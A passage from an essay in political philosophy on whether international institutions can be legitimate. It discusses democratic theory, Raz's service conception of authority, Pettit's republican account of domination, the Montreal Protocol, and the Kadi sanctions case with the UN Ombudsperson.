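Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a ‘Democratic Deficit’ in World Politics?*, replies that Dahl's standard is too high. No country has perfectly informed citizens with equal influence, so international bodies should only have to match what existing democracies achieve. Those that do about as well as the national institutions they partly replace deserve the benefit of the doubt. Dahl could agree with nearly all of this. A competition authority in Brussels may be as well run as one in Berlin, and its officials may have a good claim to decide cases, without anyone having to call it a democracy. Moravcsik's reply therefore defends international bodies better than it defends the idea that they are democratic.

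Follesdal and Hix agree with Dahl that the common good of a large and varied population is hard to identify, but they think this is a reason to argue about it in public. Officials nobody can challenge would have the same difficulty, and their decisions would hide the disagreement.

Koenig-Archibugi objects that Dahl relied on impressions to reach his conclusion, even though he spent much of his career studying democracy systematically and there is now extensive data on which states become and stay democratic. Koenig-Archibugi checks the factual assumptions on both sides against that evidence, using Dahl's own minimum conditions for a democratic state, such as free elections, free expression and the right to organise. Size alone does not rule out these conditions, since India holds national elections for nearly 1.5 billion people who speak hundreds of languages. But unlike the world's population,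 Indians already had a single state and a shared independence movement when they began to vote.

### Whether there is a world people

Democracy means rule by a demos, or people, and many critics of global democracy think that humanity is not one. Their worry is partly practical. Danes who lose a Danish election normally accept the result because they regard the winners as fellow Danes and expect to win another time. It is much less clear that they would accept a tax from a world majority on the same terms. Surveys can ask people whether they favour a world government, but can less easily show whether they would accept losing a vote in one.

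Held argued that globalisation binds countries into overlapping "communities of fate", because what happens in one determines what happens in others. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka objects that people belong to the same community of fate only if they care about one another's fate and want to share it. A pandemic can reach every country without creating that feeling.

List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009), in *Can there be a global demos?*, think that both sides have focused too much on who belongs to a people and too little on what a people must be able to do. They propose that a group of people counts as a demos if it could organise itself democratically to act much as a state does. On this definition, people need a shared culture only to the extent that they could not act together without one, and Londoners run a city together despite coming from all over the world.

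To act as a single agent, a group must, among other things, make reasonably consistent decisions, and majority voting does not guarantee them. Suppose the world splits into three equal blocs over how to spend a climate fund. In order of preference, the first bloc wants sea walls, forests, then solar power; the second wants forests, solar power, then sea walls; and the third wants solar power, sea walls, then forests. Two of the three blocs then prefer sea walls to forests, two prefer forests to solar power, and two prefer solar power to sea walls, so whatever the assembly chooses, a majority would rather have something else.

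Discussion can reduce this problem without making everyone agree. If the blocs come to see the question as how much to spend now to prevent harm later, they can place all three options on a single scale. If each bloc then favours one point on the scale and likes options less the further they are from it, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. List and Koenig-Archibugi give cross-border discussion as their example of how a world people might begin to form.

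Their argument is effective against the claim that a world people is impossible in principle. Valentini (2014), in *No global demos, no global democracy?*, reaches a similar conclusion, distinguishing four meanings of "demos" and finding that the sceptics' objection fails on each. The claim that there is no world people at present is much harder to answer. Follesdal and Hix suggest that elections might help to create one, because Americans and Europeans gave up local loyalties for national ones partly through mass elections and party competition. This seems right, but those parties were competing to control governments that could already tax and conscript their voters. Nobody knows whether elections to a much weaker body would have the same effect.

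### All affected or all subjected

Even without a single world people, each international body could answer to a people of its own. Democrats would then have to decide who belongs to that people. One principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects, and the other to everyone who has to obey it. The first dates back at least to 1295, when Edward I of England summoned his bishops and abbots to a parliament with a writ saying that what touches all should be approved by all.

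The two principles often give different answers about who should have a say. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, borrowing can become more expensive for governments in Africa and Latin America. Their citizens would have a say under the principle of affected interests, but not under the principle of subjection, because their governments do not have to obey the Federal Reserve.

People want a say in a decision because it can hurt them, and the principle of affected interests reflects this. But whom a decision affects depends on what the decision-makers choose, and even on which options they consider. A plan to build a dam affects villages downstream only if the dam is a serious possibility. So somebody has to set the agenda before anyone knows who the voters are. The philosopher Robert Goodin has shown that if possible effects count, the principle tends towards giving everyone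 a say in nearly everything. The principle also does not settle how much say each person should get when one could lose a farm and another a few dollars.

The principle of subjection more clearly identifies who should have a say. It covers people whose assets a Security Council committee orders banks to freeze, and everyone subject to an EU regulation. But it leaves out people whom an authority harms without giving them orders. Marshall Islanders would get no say in the emissions laws of large countries, though rising seas threaten their homes. The philosopher Arash Abizadeh argues that the principle covers more people than it seems to, since a country's border laws also coerce the foreigners they keep out.

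Being subject to an institution's authority is a better test of who should have an equal vote than being affected by its decisions, at least for institutions that give orders. Being affected gives people a good claim to a hearing, and to compensation if a decision harms them, but it is too indefinite to decide who votes. Neither principle is enough, because people also need an institution that can act on their votes. For example, giving a vote to everyone along a polluted river does little if no institution can make the factories stop polluting it. *Democratizing global ‘bodies politic’* argues that the boundaries of a democratic unit should depend partly on its powers.

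### One state, one vote

Once it is clear who belongs, democrats must still say what counts as an equal vote. *A comment on Dahl's skepticism*, the economist's reply printed with Dahl's chapter, raises the problem that the members of an international body are usually states of vastly different sizes, and that not all are democracies.

Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly. Under the Charter, important questions such as the budget and the admission of new members need two-thirds of the members present and voting, which is 129 if all 193 vote. On the UN's projections for 2025, from the 2024 edition of its *World Population Prospects*, the 129 least populous members have about 720 million people, a little under 9 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion. They range from Tuvalu, with fewer than 10,000 people, to Chile, with about 20 million. They could outvote the other 64 members, which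 have about 91 per cent of the world's population. The 65 smallest states, with about 1 per cent, could block such a decision.

This is a theoretical limit, since the 129 states include Israel, Cuba, Switzerland and Somalia, which are unlikely to vote as a bloc. Most Assembly resolutions are also only recommendations. But a citizen of Tuvalu has, through her government, about 150,000 times the voting weight of a citizen of India, which is hard to call political equality among individuals.

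If governments voted in proportion to population, India and China would together have about 35 per cent of the votes, enough to block any decision requiring a two-thirds majority. The eighteen most populous states could pass such a decision against the other 175. Small countries would then have little reason to join, and their sovereign equality under the Charter would mean much less.

The EU compromises between equal votes for states and equal votes for citizens. Since 2014 most laws have needed the support of 55 per cent of the governments in the Council, representing at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. This stops a coalition of small states from imposing laws on most Europeans, and it stops a few large states from imposing them on everyone else. Neither states nor citizens have equal weight under this system, and Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2009 that a union of states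 cannot fully reconcile the two kinds of equality.

Weighting votes by population would also give China's government about 17 per cent of the votes in the Assembly, on behalf of 1.4 billion people who cannot vote it out. A directly elected world assembly would let those people choose their own representatives, but only if China's government allowed a free election.

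## The view that results justify authority

Some philosophers think an international body can earn the right to rule by achieving things that people could not achieve by deciding for themselves. They compare it to a ship's captain, whom passengers do not elect but obey because they are then more likely to reach port. On this view, the unequal votes in the UN General Assembly matter only so far as they lead to worse decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* asks why international law's authority over a state should depend on that state's consent if the law can prevent wars or slow climate change only when nearly all states comply.

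### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave this idea its most influential form in the 1980s and returned to it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). He called it the service conception because it holds that authorities exist to serve the people under them. According to his normal justification thesis, A has legitimate authority over B if B would act better on the reasons that already apply to B by following A's directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. Suppose a small country's health ministry has to decide which medicines are safe to sell. It employs two pharmacologists, and a regional agency employs two hundred. The ministry already has a reason to keep dangerous drugs out of its hospitals. If it would do this better by following the agency's rulings than by judging each drug itself, the agency has legitimate authority over it by this standard.

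Raz adds that the agency should base its rulings on reasons the ministry itself has, such as patient safety, and that the ministry should let a ruling replace its own assessment. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me* quotes him as saying that the decision "is also meant to replace the reasons on which it depends". Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose the ministry judges 70 of every hundred drugs correctly and the agency 90. If the ministry follows the agency only when the two agree, it acts as it would have alone and gets 70 right. To get 90, it must also follow the agency when it thinks the agency is wrong. The agency's rulings therefore give the ministry a content-independent reason to comply.

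Raz's 2006 article sets two limits on the view that results justify authority. The independence condition confines authority to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker might choose better spouses than people choose for themselves, but that does not give the matchmaker a right to decide whom they marry. The second limit is that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, because someone who follows a good authority by luck could as easily have followed a bad one.

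### From people to states

The philosopher John Tasioulas has applied Raz's account to international law. One consequence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the legitimacy of international law can vary by area of law and by state. The law on the use of force might have authority while trade law lacks it, and human rights law might have authority only over the states that would do better by deferring to it.

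This leaves room for states to claim exemptions. An American official could argue that the limits on using force bind other countries but not the United States, whose military strength lets it serve justice in ways they cannot. Poor countries could also argue that some trade or environmental rules burden them too heavily to bind them. The American argument is weak on Raz's own terms, because it assumes that the strong state's judgement is good. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because they were sure it had weapons of mass destruction, but it had none. A state that exempts itself whenever it is confident is acting like the ministry that follows the agency's advice only when it already agrees with it.

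A state might also claim, as a person can, that some matters are its own to decide even if it decides them badly. Scherz, in *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!*, agrees but thinks such matters are few, because most of what a government does affects its own citizens or people abroad, and it has duties to both. On her account, international institutions could have authority over how a government treats prisoners, but not over its choice of national anthem.

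Weak enforcement is a further difficulty. On Raz's account, a body's right to rule depends partly on its actual power, because an authority that few obey cannot solve the problems that were supposed to justify it. However, the body can rely on power that others hold. The political scientist Beth Simmons found that human rights treaties improve governments' conduct mainly through domestic politics, with little help from foreign states.

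### Output legitimacy

Political scientists usually call legitimacy based on results "output legitimacy", a term from Fritz Scharpf's work on the European Union. Scharpf distinguished government by the people, which gets its legitimacy from citizens' participation, from government for the people, which gets it from solving shared problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation leave unsolved. He did not offer output as a complete substitute for participation.

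Scharpf's idea differs from Raz's in who has to benefit. His standard is the common interest of a community, so a European interest rate that suited the euro area as a whole could support the authority of the bank that set it, even if the rate were wrong for Greece. On Raz's account, accepting the rate would have to help Greece act better on its own reasons. Raz also thinks people can be mistaken about the reasons that apply to them, while Scharpf stays closer to the interests that members of a community recognise as shared. Scharpf wanted safeguards, such as elections, courts and independent experts, to keep rulers working for those interests. After the euro crisis he argued that the monetary union had failed on results as well as on participation, which shows that a body relying on results can quickly lose its claim to authority.

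### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed to cut them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Because they expected the science to change, they included a procedure, called adjustment, for tightening the limits. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. The International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the clause that makes these decisions "binding on all Parties", normally six months after the treaty's depositary circulates them. A government that voted against an adjustment must either comply or leave the treaty. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

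At first the states in favour also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption, so the largest users could block a change together. The London Amendment of 1990, as published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced this with a requirement for separate majorities of the developing countries and of the rest. About 150 of the 198 parties now count as developing, which is more than two-thirds, so without this rule they could set the rich countries' limits by themselves.

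The parties soon used the procedure, adopting adjustments in Copenhagen in 1992 that bind every party, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. In 1995 they tightened the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less harm to ozone than CFCs and which industry was using to replace them. The existing limit for a developed country was its 1989 consumption of HCFCs plus 3.1 per cent of its 1989 consumption of CFCs, with each chemical weighted by the harm it does to ozone. The International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that the parties cut the 3.1 per cent to 2.8. For a country that had used 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 1,000 of HCFCs, the limit fell from 4,100 tonnes to 3,800.

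The Montreal Protocol has had unusually good results. The United Nations (2018) reported that the ozone layer was healing and should recover by around the middle of the century. In 2022 the protocol's scientific panel expected ozone to return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. By 2022 governments had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty bans.

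Raz's account fits this case well. Every government had a reason to protect its people from skin cancer and to avoid harming people elsewhere, but one country's cuts in CFCs would have done little, and its chemical companies would have lobbied against them. No country can claim the matter as its own business, since CFCs released in one country thin the ozone layer over all of them.

The Montreal Protocol is weaker support for the claim that results alone justify authority. Every state joined it and so agreed in advance to majority decisions, and in practice the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus. Developing countries also got extra time to comply and a fund to help pay for the change. People who think authority depends on state consent can therefore also cite the protocol as a success.

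### Who judges the results

People can check the ozone layer with instruments that no single government controls, so they don't have to take a government's word for its condition. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years when they should have been falling. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

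No instrument can show in the same way whether the WTO's patent rules are good. Economists can estimate how much the rules raise the price of medicines and how many new drugs they encourage, but people who accept those estimates may still disagree about how to weigh a cheaper drug today against a better one in twenty years. Scherz, drawing on the philosopher Fabienne Peter, thinks this is a serious problem for Raz if legitimacy depends on the facts about what people have reason to do. When reasonable people dispute those facts, telling them to obey whoever gets the facts right doesn't help them. Peter thinks people can know that some decisions are wrong, such as a decision to promote slavery, but that most political questions are less clear.

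Raz's best reply is his requirement that subjects be able to know whether an authority is legitimate. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a paper on whether a superintelligent AI could govern, points out that people need not understand an authority's reasoning as long as they can assess its track record. A ruler who hides the record, or jails the statisticians who publish it, therefore fails Raz's requirement even if the record is excellent. This is a good answer to rulers who vouch for themselves, but it does not help with patents, where the record is public and people disagree about what counts as success.

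### Compared with what

Raz's thesis requires that people do better by following an authority than by deciding for themselves. This standard is easy to meet when a problem needs common rules, because almost any rules are better than none. Suppose the ozone treaty had given rich countries thirty years to phase out CFCs and poor countries five. A poor country might still have done better under that treaty than without one. Buchanan and Keohane require a comparison with other feasible institutions, though only as one criterion among several. A follower of Raz can make the same comparison by saying that people also have reason to set up a fairer institution and to follow it once it exists.

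This reply works only if someone can set up the fairer body. A gangster who burns down the shops of people who do not pay him gives shopkeepers a reason to pay, but Raz can easily deny him authority because the gangster's own threat created that reason. A ruler who disbands every independent fire brigade and then runs a good one is a harder case. Fires are a danger whether or not he rules, and people will be safer if they obey his fire officers. Those officers seem to have authority under Raz's thesis, and it is hard to object to that during a fire. But the ruler should get no credit for outperforming brigades he abolished, so the fair comparison is with the brigades people would otherwise have had. Raz's formula does not include that comparison, so a defender has to add it.

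### Experts and bosses

Even a ruler with a checkable record and no better rival may face the objection that the philosopher David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. As Rost summarises it, superior knowledge does not by itself confer authority. A doctor may know what a patient should eat, and the patient may be foolish to ignore her, but she cannot order him to follow her advice. Tasioulas makes a similar point about international bodies that claim to know more because they pool knowledge from many cultures. Their knowledge gives others a reason to believe what they report, but showing that others must obey them takes a further argument. Sometimes even the claim to better judgement is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study which found that judges at the International Court of Justice tend to side with the states their home governments side with in the General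 Assembly.

A defender of Raz can answer that many authorities do not rest on expertise. Governments settled on 2.8 per cent in the HCFC formula because they needed a single number and a procedure for choosing it, not because they had discovered that 2.8 was correct. A country that would have preferred 2.5 or 3 still had good reason to use the number that everyone else was using. Other people's safety also matters, since a country that keeps making CFCs harms everyone, unlike a patient who ignores his diet and mostly harms himself. Estlund accepts something like this. In his example, a flight attendant starts giving orders after a plane crash so that passengers can help the injured, and a passenger cannot escape the duty to obey by saying that he never agreed to it.

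These answers are convincing for emergencies and for problems where everyone needs a common rule, but less convincing for ordinary politics. Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that Raz's thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate, and Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that sound outcomes cannot fully explain why democratic decisions bind people. If a parliament passes a slightly worse tax law than a clever official would have written, the official does not gain the right to replace it. Some of Raz's defenders respond that people also have a reason to treat one another as equals, and that they act on it by following democratic laws. But Scherz, in *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power*, objects that this makes the theory too vague, because it no longer specifies which reasons ground authority. A democrat and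 a believer in rule by experts could both accept it without settling their disagreement.

### An effective ruler nobody chose

Raz's conditions do not require a ruler to be chosen. A ruler who seized power could therefore have authority over vaccination or air traffic if people did better by following his rules there. That authority would depend on the subject and the person. Success with vaccines would not entitle him to run the schools, and a minority that his rules served badly would not owe him obedience, however well the majority did. He also could not gain authority over people's marriages or beliefs, where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly. This is much less authority than such rulers usually claim. Whether good performance over many years could give him a more general right to rule is a separate question.

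Raz did not think his theory recommended a single ruler for the world. In *The Future of State Sovereignty* (2017), he wrote that advocates of progress towards world government see many of the present system's defects but are blind to the evils a world government would bring.

Follesdal and Hix worry that nothing ensures a benevolent king will go on giving people what they want, and the same worry applies here. If an unchosen ruler stopped serving people, they would no longer have a duty to obey him on Raz's account, but they would have no way to remove him.

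## The view that authority must be open to challenge and control by those under it

Republicans object above all to a ruler who serves people well but whom they cannot remove. Their tradition, which is unrelated to the American party, began with defenders of the Roman Republic such as Polybius and Cicero. Writers revived it in Renaissance Italy, in seventeenth-century England and during the American war of independence. Its leading theorist today is the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power over them, and that a government has the right to rule only if the people under it share control of it.

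### Interference and domination

In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) says that one person dominates another to the extent that he can deliberately interfere in her choices without her permission or control. He might take away one of her options, attach a penalty to one, or deceive her about what they are. He dominates her even if he never uses this power.

Pettit thinks a slave is unfree even if her kind master lets her marry, travel and keep what she earns, because she can do these things only as long as he is willing. If freedom were only the absence of interference, she would be free, since nobody interferes with her. Pettit's milder example comes from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald indulges his wife Nora in nearly everything, though the law and customs of the time let him stop her whenever he likes.

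Interference can also occur without domination. A gambler gives his sister his bank card and tells her not to return it before the end of the month, however much he begs. When she refuses him on the tenth, she interferes with what he wants, but on his instructions, and he can choose not to renew the arrangement. Pettit wants the law to relate to citizens roughly as the sister relates to the gambler. A tax takes people's money whether or not they want to pay, but it need not make them less free if they control the government that levies it.

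Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who define freedom by what other people prevent someone from doing, think they can explain why a kind master's slave is unfree without a separate idea of domination. They argue that the master may change his mind, and that the more likely he is to stop her, the less free she is. Pettit objects that, on this view, she could make herself freer by flattering him, since flattery makes interference less likely. Carter and Kramer answer that having to flatter him is itself a loss of freedom, because she cannot both speak her mind and count on doing as she likes. Their answer covers most real masters, but not one whose kindness is completely reliable. Anyone who still thinks that master's slave is unfree is probably objecting to her inferior position rather than to anything she is likely to lose.

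No society can protect every choice, since some choices harm others. Pettit therefore argues for protecting a set of basic liberties that everyone can exercise at once, such as speech, religion, association, and the choice of work and home. He suggests that people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, a standard he calls the "eyeball test."

### Control of the state

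A state that protects its citizens from one another may still dominate them. Under a benevolent colonial governor, people might be safe from their neighbours and employers but still be at the governor's mercy. Pettit calls this public domination, and distinguishes it from the private domination of citizens by one another.

Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, rejects theories that rest a state's legitimacy on the benefits it delivers or on its rulers' wisdom and virtue. A state could do well on both and still hold its citizens in its power. For Pettit, legitimacy depends on whether the state imposes a will of its own on them. Citizens might prevent this by each consenting to the state, but hardly anyone has had a real chance to refuse. They might also prevent it through majority votes, but where a country has a permanent ethnic or religious minority, the majority's will may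 be as alien to that minority as a foreign ruler's. Pettit asks that citizens have an equal share in limiting what the state may do in their name, though they do not have to direct everything it does.

In his book *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit adds that this control must be effective and must not depend on the government's willingness to put up with it. A king still dominates his subjects if he takes his parliament's advice only because he wants to.

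According to Pettit, control of this kind can grow out of long public argument. People who disagree about policies come to share some standards for judging them, such as free speech and the rule of law. If officials who breach those standards face opposition and dismissal, the government can choose only among policies that the standards allow. Pettit's test of success is whether people can regard decisions that go against them as tough luck. Someone who has a prison built near his home should be able to think of it like a storm, with no reason to see a hostile or partial will behind it. One prison may be bad luck, but residents have grounds for suspicion if their town also gets the landfill and the motorway and most of them belong to one minority.

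In Pettit's view, the duty to obey a law comes mainly from the law's fairness and people's reliance on it, so foreign residents have the same duty as citizens. A state's legitimacy requires only that people who oppose its laws do so within the system. They may use elections, courts, the press and demonstrations, or break a law openly and accept the punishment, but they may not overthrow the regime. By this definition, the American founders overthrew a regime in 1787 when they replaced the Articles of Confederation by a procedure the Articles did not allow, even though they had popular support.

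This duty is less demanding than the content-independent reasons for following rules that Buchanan and Keohane look for. It also requires the state to give its opponents somewhere to take their objections, and a government that closes its courts to them has little ground to complain when they stop using the courts.

### From citizens to peoples

Pettit leaves open whether a world republic would be better, but he does not propose one. He thinks states are here to stay, because any state that dissolved itself would hand its territory to another. In a world of states, he says, every human being should belong to a people that controls its own state, and no such people should be at the mercy of an outside power. By a "people" he means the population of a state. Its members need not share a language, religion or ethnic origin, so he avoids much of the dispute about whether humanity is a people.

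The outside power may be another state that threatens invasion or sanctions, a company that will move its factories abroad unless the government cuts its taxes, a church that can excommunicate voters, or an armed network. Pettit includes the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the WTO among the bodies that could dominate a people, for example by threatening to withhold money or recognition from a government that rejects their preferred policy. A poor country can therefore lose its freedom to an agency whose officials want to help it.

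Pettit starts from a state that represents its citizens because they control it. The decisions of such a state are theirs, so an outsider who bullies the government also bullies them. A dictator's subjects do not control his decisions, so shielding him from all outside pressure would protect his power over them. Pettit gives no state the liberty to oppress its own people, or to exhaust shared fishing grounds or add to dangerous climate change at everyone else's expense. Just as one person's freedom does not include a right to hit others, a people's freedom covers only those choices that all peoples can make at the same time. Like Lefkowitz, Pettit can therefore say that a state has no right to refuse to help protect the ozone layer.

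Pettit looks for safeguards in relations between states, which need a body of international law that defines the choices each people may make for itself, and enough organisation to enforce it. Weak states can also combine to defend their rights against a strong one. In a 2010 article, *A Republican Law of Peoples*, he stressed the value of international forums in which states have to argue from considerations that every member accepts as relevant, since a strong government cannot openly argue there that others should give way to its strength. International agencies should remain under the control of the states that created them.

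Pettit judges the outcome by whether the representatives of different countries can speak frankly to one another, without anyone having to speak as a supplicant or being entitled to speak as a master. The Uruguay Round fails this test, because a trade minister whose country stood to lose its access to the two biggest markets could not speak frankly about the patent rules. Like Christiano's association of democracies, Pettit's order depends on bargaining conditions that poor countries seldom enjoy.

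The forums have also had mixed success with strong states. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and arming rebels there. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. It had to defend itself in public, and its reputation suffered somewhat, but Nicaragua never got the reparations the court said it was owed.

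### Structures, and people without a state that represents them

Some critics share Pettit's hostility to domination but think he defines it too narrowly, because he counts only people and organisations as dominators. A country that depends on coffee exports can lose a third of its income when the price falls in New York, although nobody decided that it should. The critics say Pettit treats peoples as more separate, and states as more self-sufficient, than they are in a world economy where harm often cannot be traced to a particular person or organisation.

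Pettit accepts part of this. He keeps domination as a relation between agents, but he uses the term "structural domination" for living under arrangements that make it easier for some agents to dominate others, and he says these arrangements will often need attention first. His account covers the coffee exporter that has to borrow from the International Monetary Fund and then take its orders, but it treats the fall in price itself like a drought, not as a loss of freedom. A critic can fairly reply that, unlike the weather, the rules of trade were written by people and could be rewritten. Both sides may want the same reforms while disagreeing about whether the exporter is unfree or is suffering some other injustice.

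*Globalising Sovereignty* (2015), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, tests Pettit's assumptions against international law as governments practise it, mostly in economic matters. Many treaties let a foreign investor sue a government before arbitrators. In one case the article cites, the American company Ethyl sued Canada over a ban on trade in a petrol additive the company made. In 1998, soon after the arbitrators agreed to hear the case, Canada withdrew the ban and paid Ethyl about 13 million US dollars, though a domestic trade panel had also ruled against the ban. Canada is the sort of state Pettit starts from, it had agreed to the treaty, and it could leave. It is harder to say that some poorer countries meet these conditions. In the early 2000s, the UN's trade and development agency brought officials of least developed countries together for week-long rounds to negotiate investment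 treaties in bulk. Even a government that represents its people quite well can sign a treaty whose consequences it has had no time to study.

The article also notes that Pettit's sharp line between representative and unrepresentative states is hard to maintain, since no existing state is fully representative by his own standard. His account offers less to people in unrepresentative states. In his 2010 article, representative states first secure one another against domination, then do what they usefully can to help everyone else acquire a representative state. His 2016 article puts more weight on the claim that every human being should belong to a free people. But that claim does not settle who may speak for someone in Riyadh or Pyongyang in the meantime, when an international body makes a decision about her.

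In *Antipower, Agency, and the Republican Case for Global Institutional Pluralism*, Macdonald offers a way to include such people. She distinguishes a powerful organisation's members, who help form its aims, from its subjects, who live with what it does. Citizens of a democracy are both, but someone can easily be subject to an organisation without being a member. Macdonald wants to keep powerful organisations, because people achieve a great deal through them, but to reduce the extent to which anyone is merely their subject. She uses "antipower", an early term of Pettit's, for the organised groups that join in, resist and contain the exercise of power.

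She argues that institutional design alone cannot create antipower, which also needs suitable material and cultural conditions. Because those conditions vary so much across the world, she expects global institutions to be loose and plural. People under an international body can therefore begin to push back without waiting for a good government or a world parliament. But groups with money and lawyers will do so more easily than others, and a plural system has no built-in way to correct this.

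### Whether a protector must dominate

Anyone who holds the powerful in check needs power too. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Niko Kolodny think this makes freedom from domination, in Pettit's sense, unattainable. A police force strong enough to stop a bully could bully people itself. Voters strong enough to restrain the police could turn on any one of them, and no individual controls whether the others combine against her. Kolodny suggests that people misdescribe their complaint against a master. Others always have the power to interfere with them, but the master also ranks above them, and they resent this inferiority.

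Frank Lovett and Pettit replied to Simpson that people who could combine but have not done so are not yet an agent. They have no common purpose and cannot decide to interfere with anyone, so they are at most a source of future domination. The difficulty of interfering also matters, since a slave owner can interfere whenever he likes, while millions of citizens would have to find one another, agree on a victim and get past the courts. Simpson responded that freedom would then depend on trust in other people, which republicans had hoped to do without.

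Lovett and Pettit's reply is persuasive for a large and divided population, but not for a group that is already organised, such as a party with a permanent majority, or the five permanent members of the Security Council when they agree. An international authority strong enough to protect Nicaragua from the United States would be an organised group of this kind, so Pettit has reason to prefer many states that can join forces against the strongest. That arrangement works only while the others together can still resist the strongest, so it would fail against a ruler far more capable than all its subjects.

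### The Kadi case

The Security Council's sanctions lists created this problem for individuals. In October 2001 the committee that ran the list of suspected Al-Qaida and Taliban associates added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, and the European Union froze his assets by regulation. He denied any link to terrorism, but the committee met in private and he could not see its evidence. At first, a listed person had to persuade his own government to take up his case, and Kadi's government was a monarchy that its citizens did not control. The committee's fifteen members decided by consensus, so any one of them could keep a person on the list.

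Kadi challenged the sanctions in the EU's courts. In 2005 the lower court ruled against him because it held that obligations under the UN Charter come before other law. It checked the sanctions only against peremptory norms, the few rules that states may not set aside, and found no breach. In 2008 the Court of Justice overturned that decision. It said it was reviewing only the EU regulation that carried out the Security Council's resolution, not the resolution itself, and held that no international agreement could release the EU from respecting fundamental rights in its own laws. Because Kadi had been given no reasons and no hearing, the court annulled the regulation as it applied to him, but it gave the EU three months to correct these failings.

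The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the committee's reasons, considered his comments and listed him again. He sued again and won in 2010, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice upheld that judgment. The Court said that judges must verify that at least one of the reasons has a sufficiently solid factual basis, and that nothing the EU authorities had produced met this standard. The committee had already removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, eleven years after adding him.

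Several governments thought the court was wrong. The United Kingdom and France had argued for the regulation, and they had a serious argument. Financial sanctions work only if nearly every country applies them, since suspects will move their money to any country that does not. If each court may decide which of the Council's decisions to apply, sanctions will have gaps, and smaller powers may learn that they too can choose which decisions to follow. But the Council could meet this objection by giving people a fair hearing itself. It took a step in that direction fifteen months after the 2008 judgment.

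### The Ombudsperson

In December 2009 the Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson, held by an independent official who receives requests from people and organisations to be removed from the Al-Qaida sanctions list. The Charity & Security Network, an American group that follows sanctions policy, says the Council was responding to complaints about the lack of due process. The first Ombudsperson was the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost. By early 2011 she had received seven requests and accepted six, five of them from individuals, according to UN News' *Security Council stresses need for due process in Al-Qaida sanctions regime* (2011). She depended on states for evidence and reported that she was trying to get as much information from them as possible.

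According to the United Nations, the Ombudsperson first spends about four months collecting information from the governments concerned and from UN bodies. The Ombudsperson then spends about two months in dialogue with the petitioner, putting the allegations to him and hearing his answers. Either period can last longer. Throughout, the Ombudsperson considers whether there is enough information today to provide a reasonable and credible basis for keeping the name on the list, so someone who once helped Al-Qaida can succeed by showing that he has broken with it. The Ombudsperson then sends the committee a report with the main arguments and a recommendation.

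At first the committee could ignore the report. According to a United Nations notice, since 2011 a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect automatically after a fixed period, unless all fifteen members want to keep the name or the matter goes to the Security Council. One objection is no longer enough to keep someone listed, but a member that objects can still ask for a referral to the Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays. As of May 2024, the committee had never overturned a recommendation.

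By August 2018 the committee had decided 74 requests and granted 57 (United Nations, 2018). It had granted 65 of 88 by December 2021 (United Nations, 2021) and 71 of 102 by September 2024 (United Nations, 2024). About 70 per cent of petitioners had succeeded by then, but the rate has fallen. The committee granted 14 of the 28 requests it decided between August 2018 and September 2024. In June 2025 it removed another entry after an Ombudsperson's report, according to a UN press release reposted by Bahamas Customs, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*.

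The early success rate shows that many people were kept on the list without sufficient justification. It does not show that most listings were wrong, because people with strong cases had more reason to apply and probably applied first. That order may also explain much of the decline in the success rate, though a stricter approach to newer suspects linked to Islamic State would produce the same pattern.

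The Ombudsperson's office has made a large difference to the people concerned. It already existed in its stronger form by the 2013 judgment, but the Court of Justice still did not accept it as a substitute for a court. A petitioner may never see the intelligence against him, because governments decide what to disclose. He also gets no compensation for the years his assets were frozen. Ombudspersons have worked on consultancy contracts, which several of them have criticised as unsuited to an independent reviewer. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, has held the post since February 2022.

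The Ombudsperson's office also covers only one of the UN's sanctions lists. In June 2011 the Council put the Taliban on a separate list, outside the Ombudsperson's mandate. People on that list and the others apply for removal through a "focal point" in the UN secretariat, which cannot make a recommendation that takes effect by default. On 5 October 2026 the committee for the sanctions on Saddam Hussein's former government removed one entry, as Bahamas Customs also records, but the committee's members alone made that decision.

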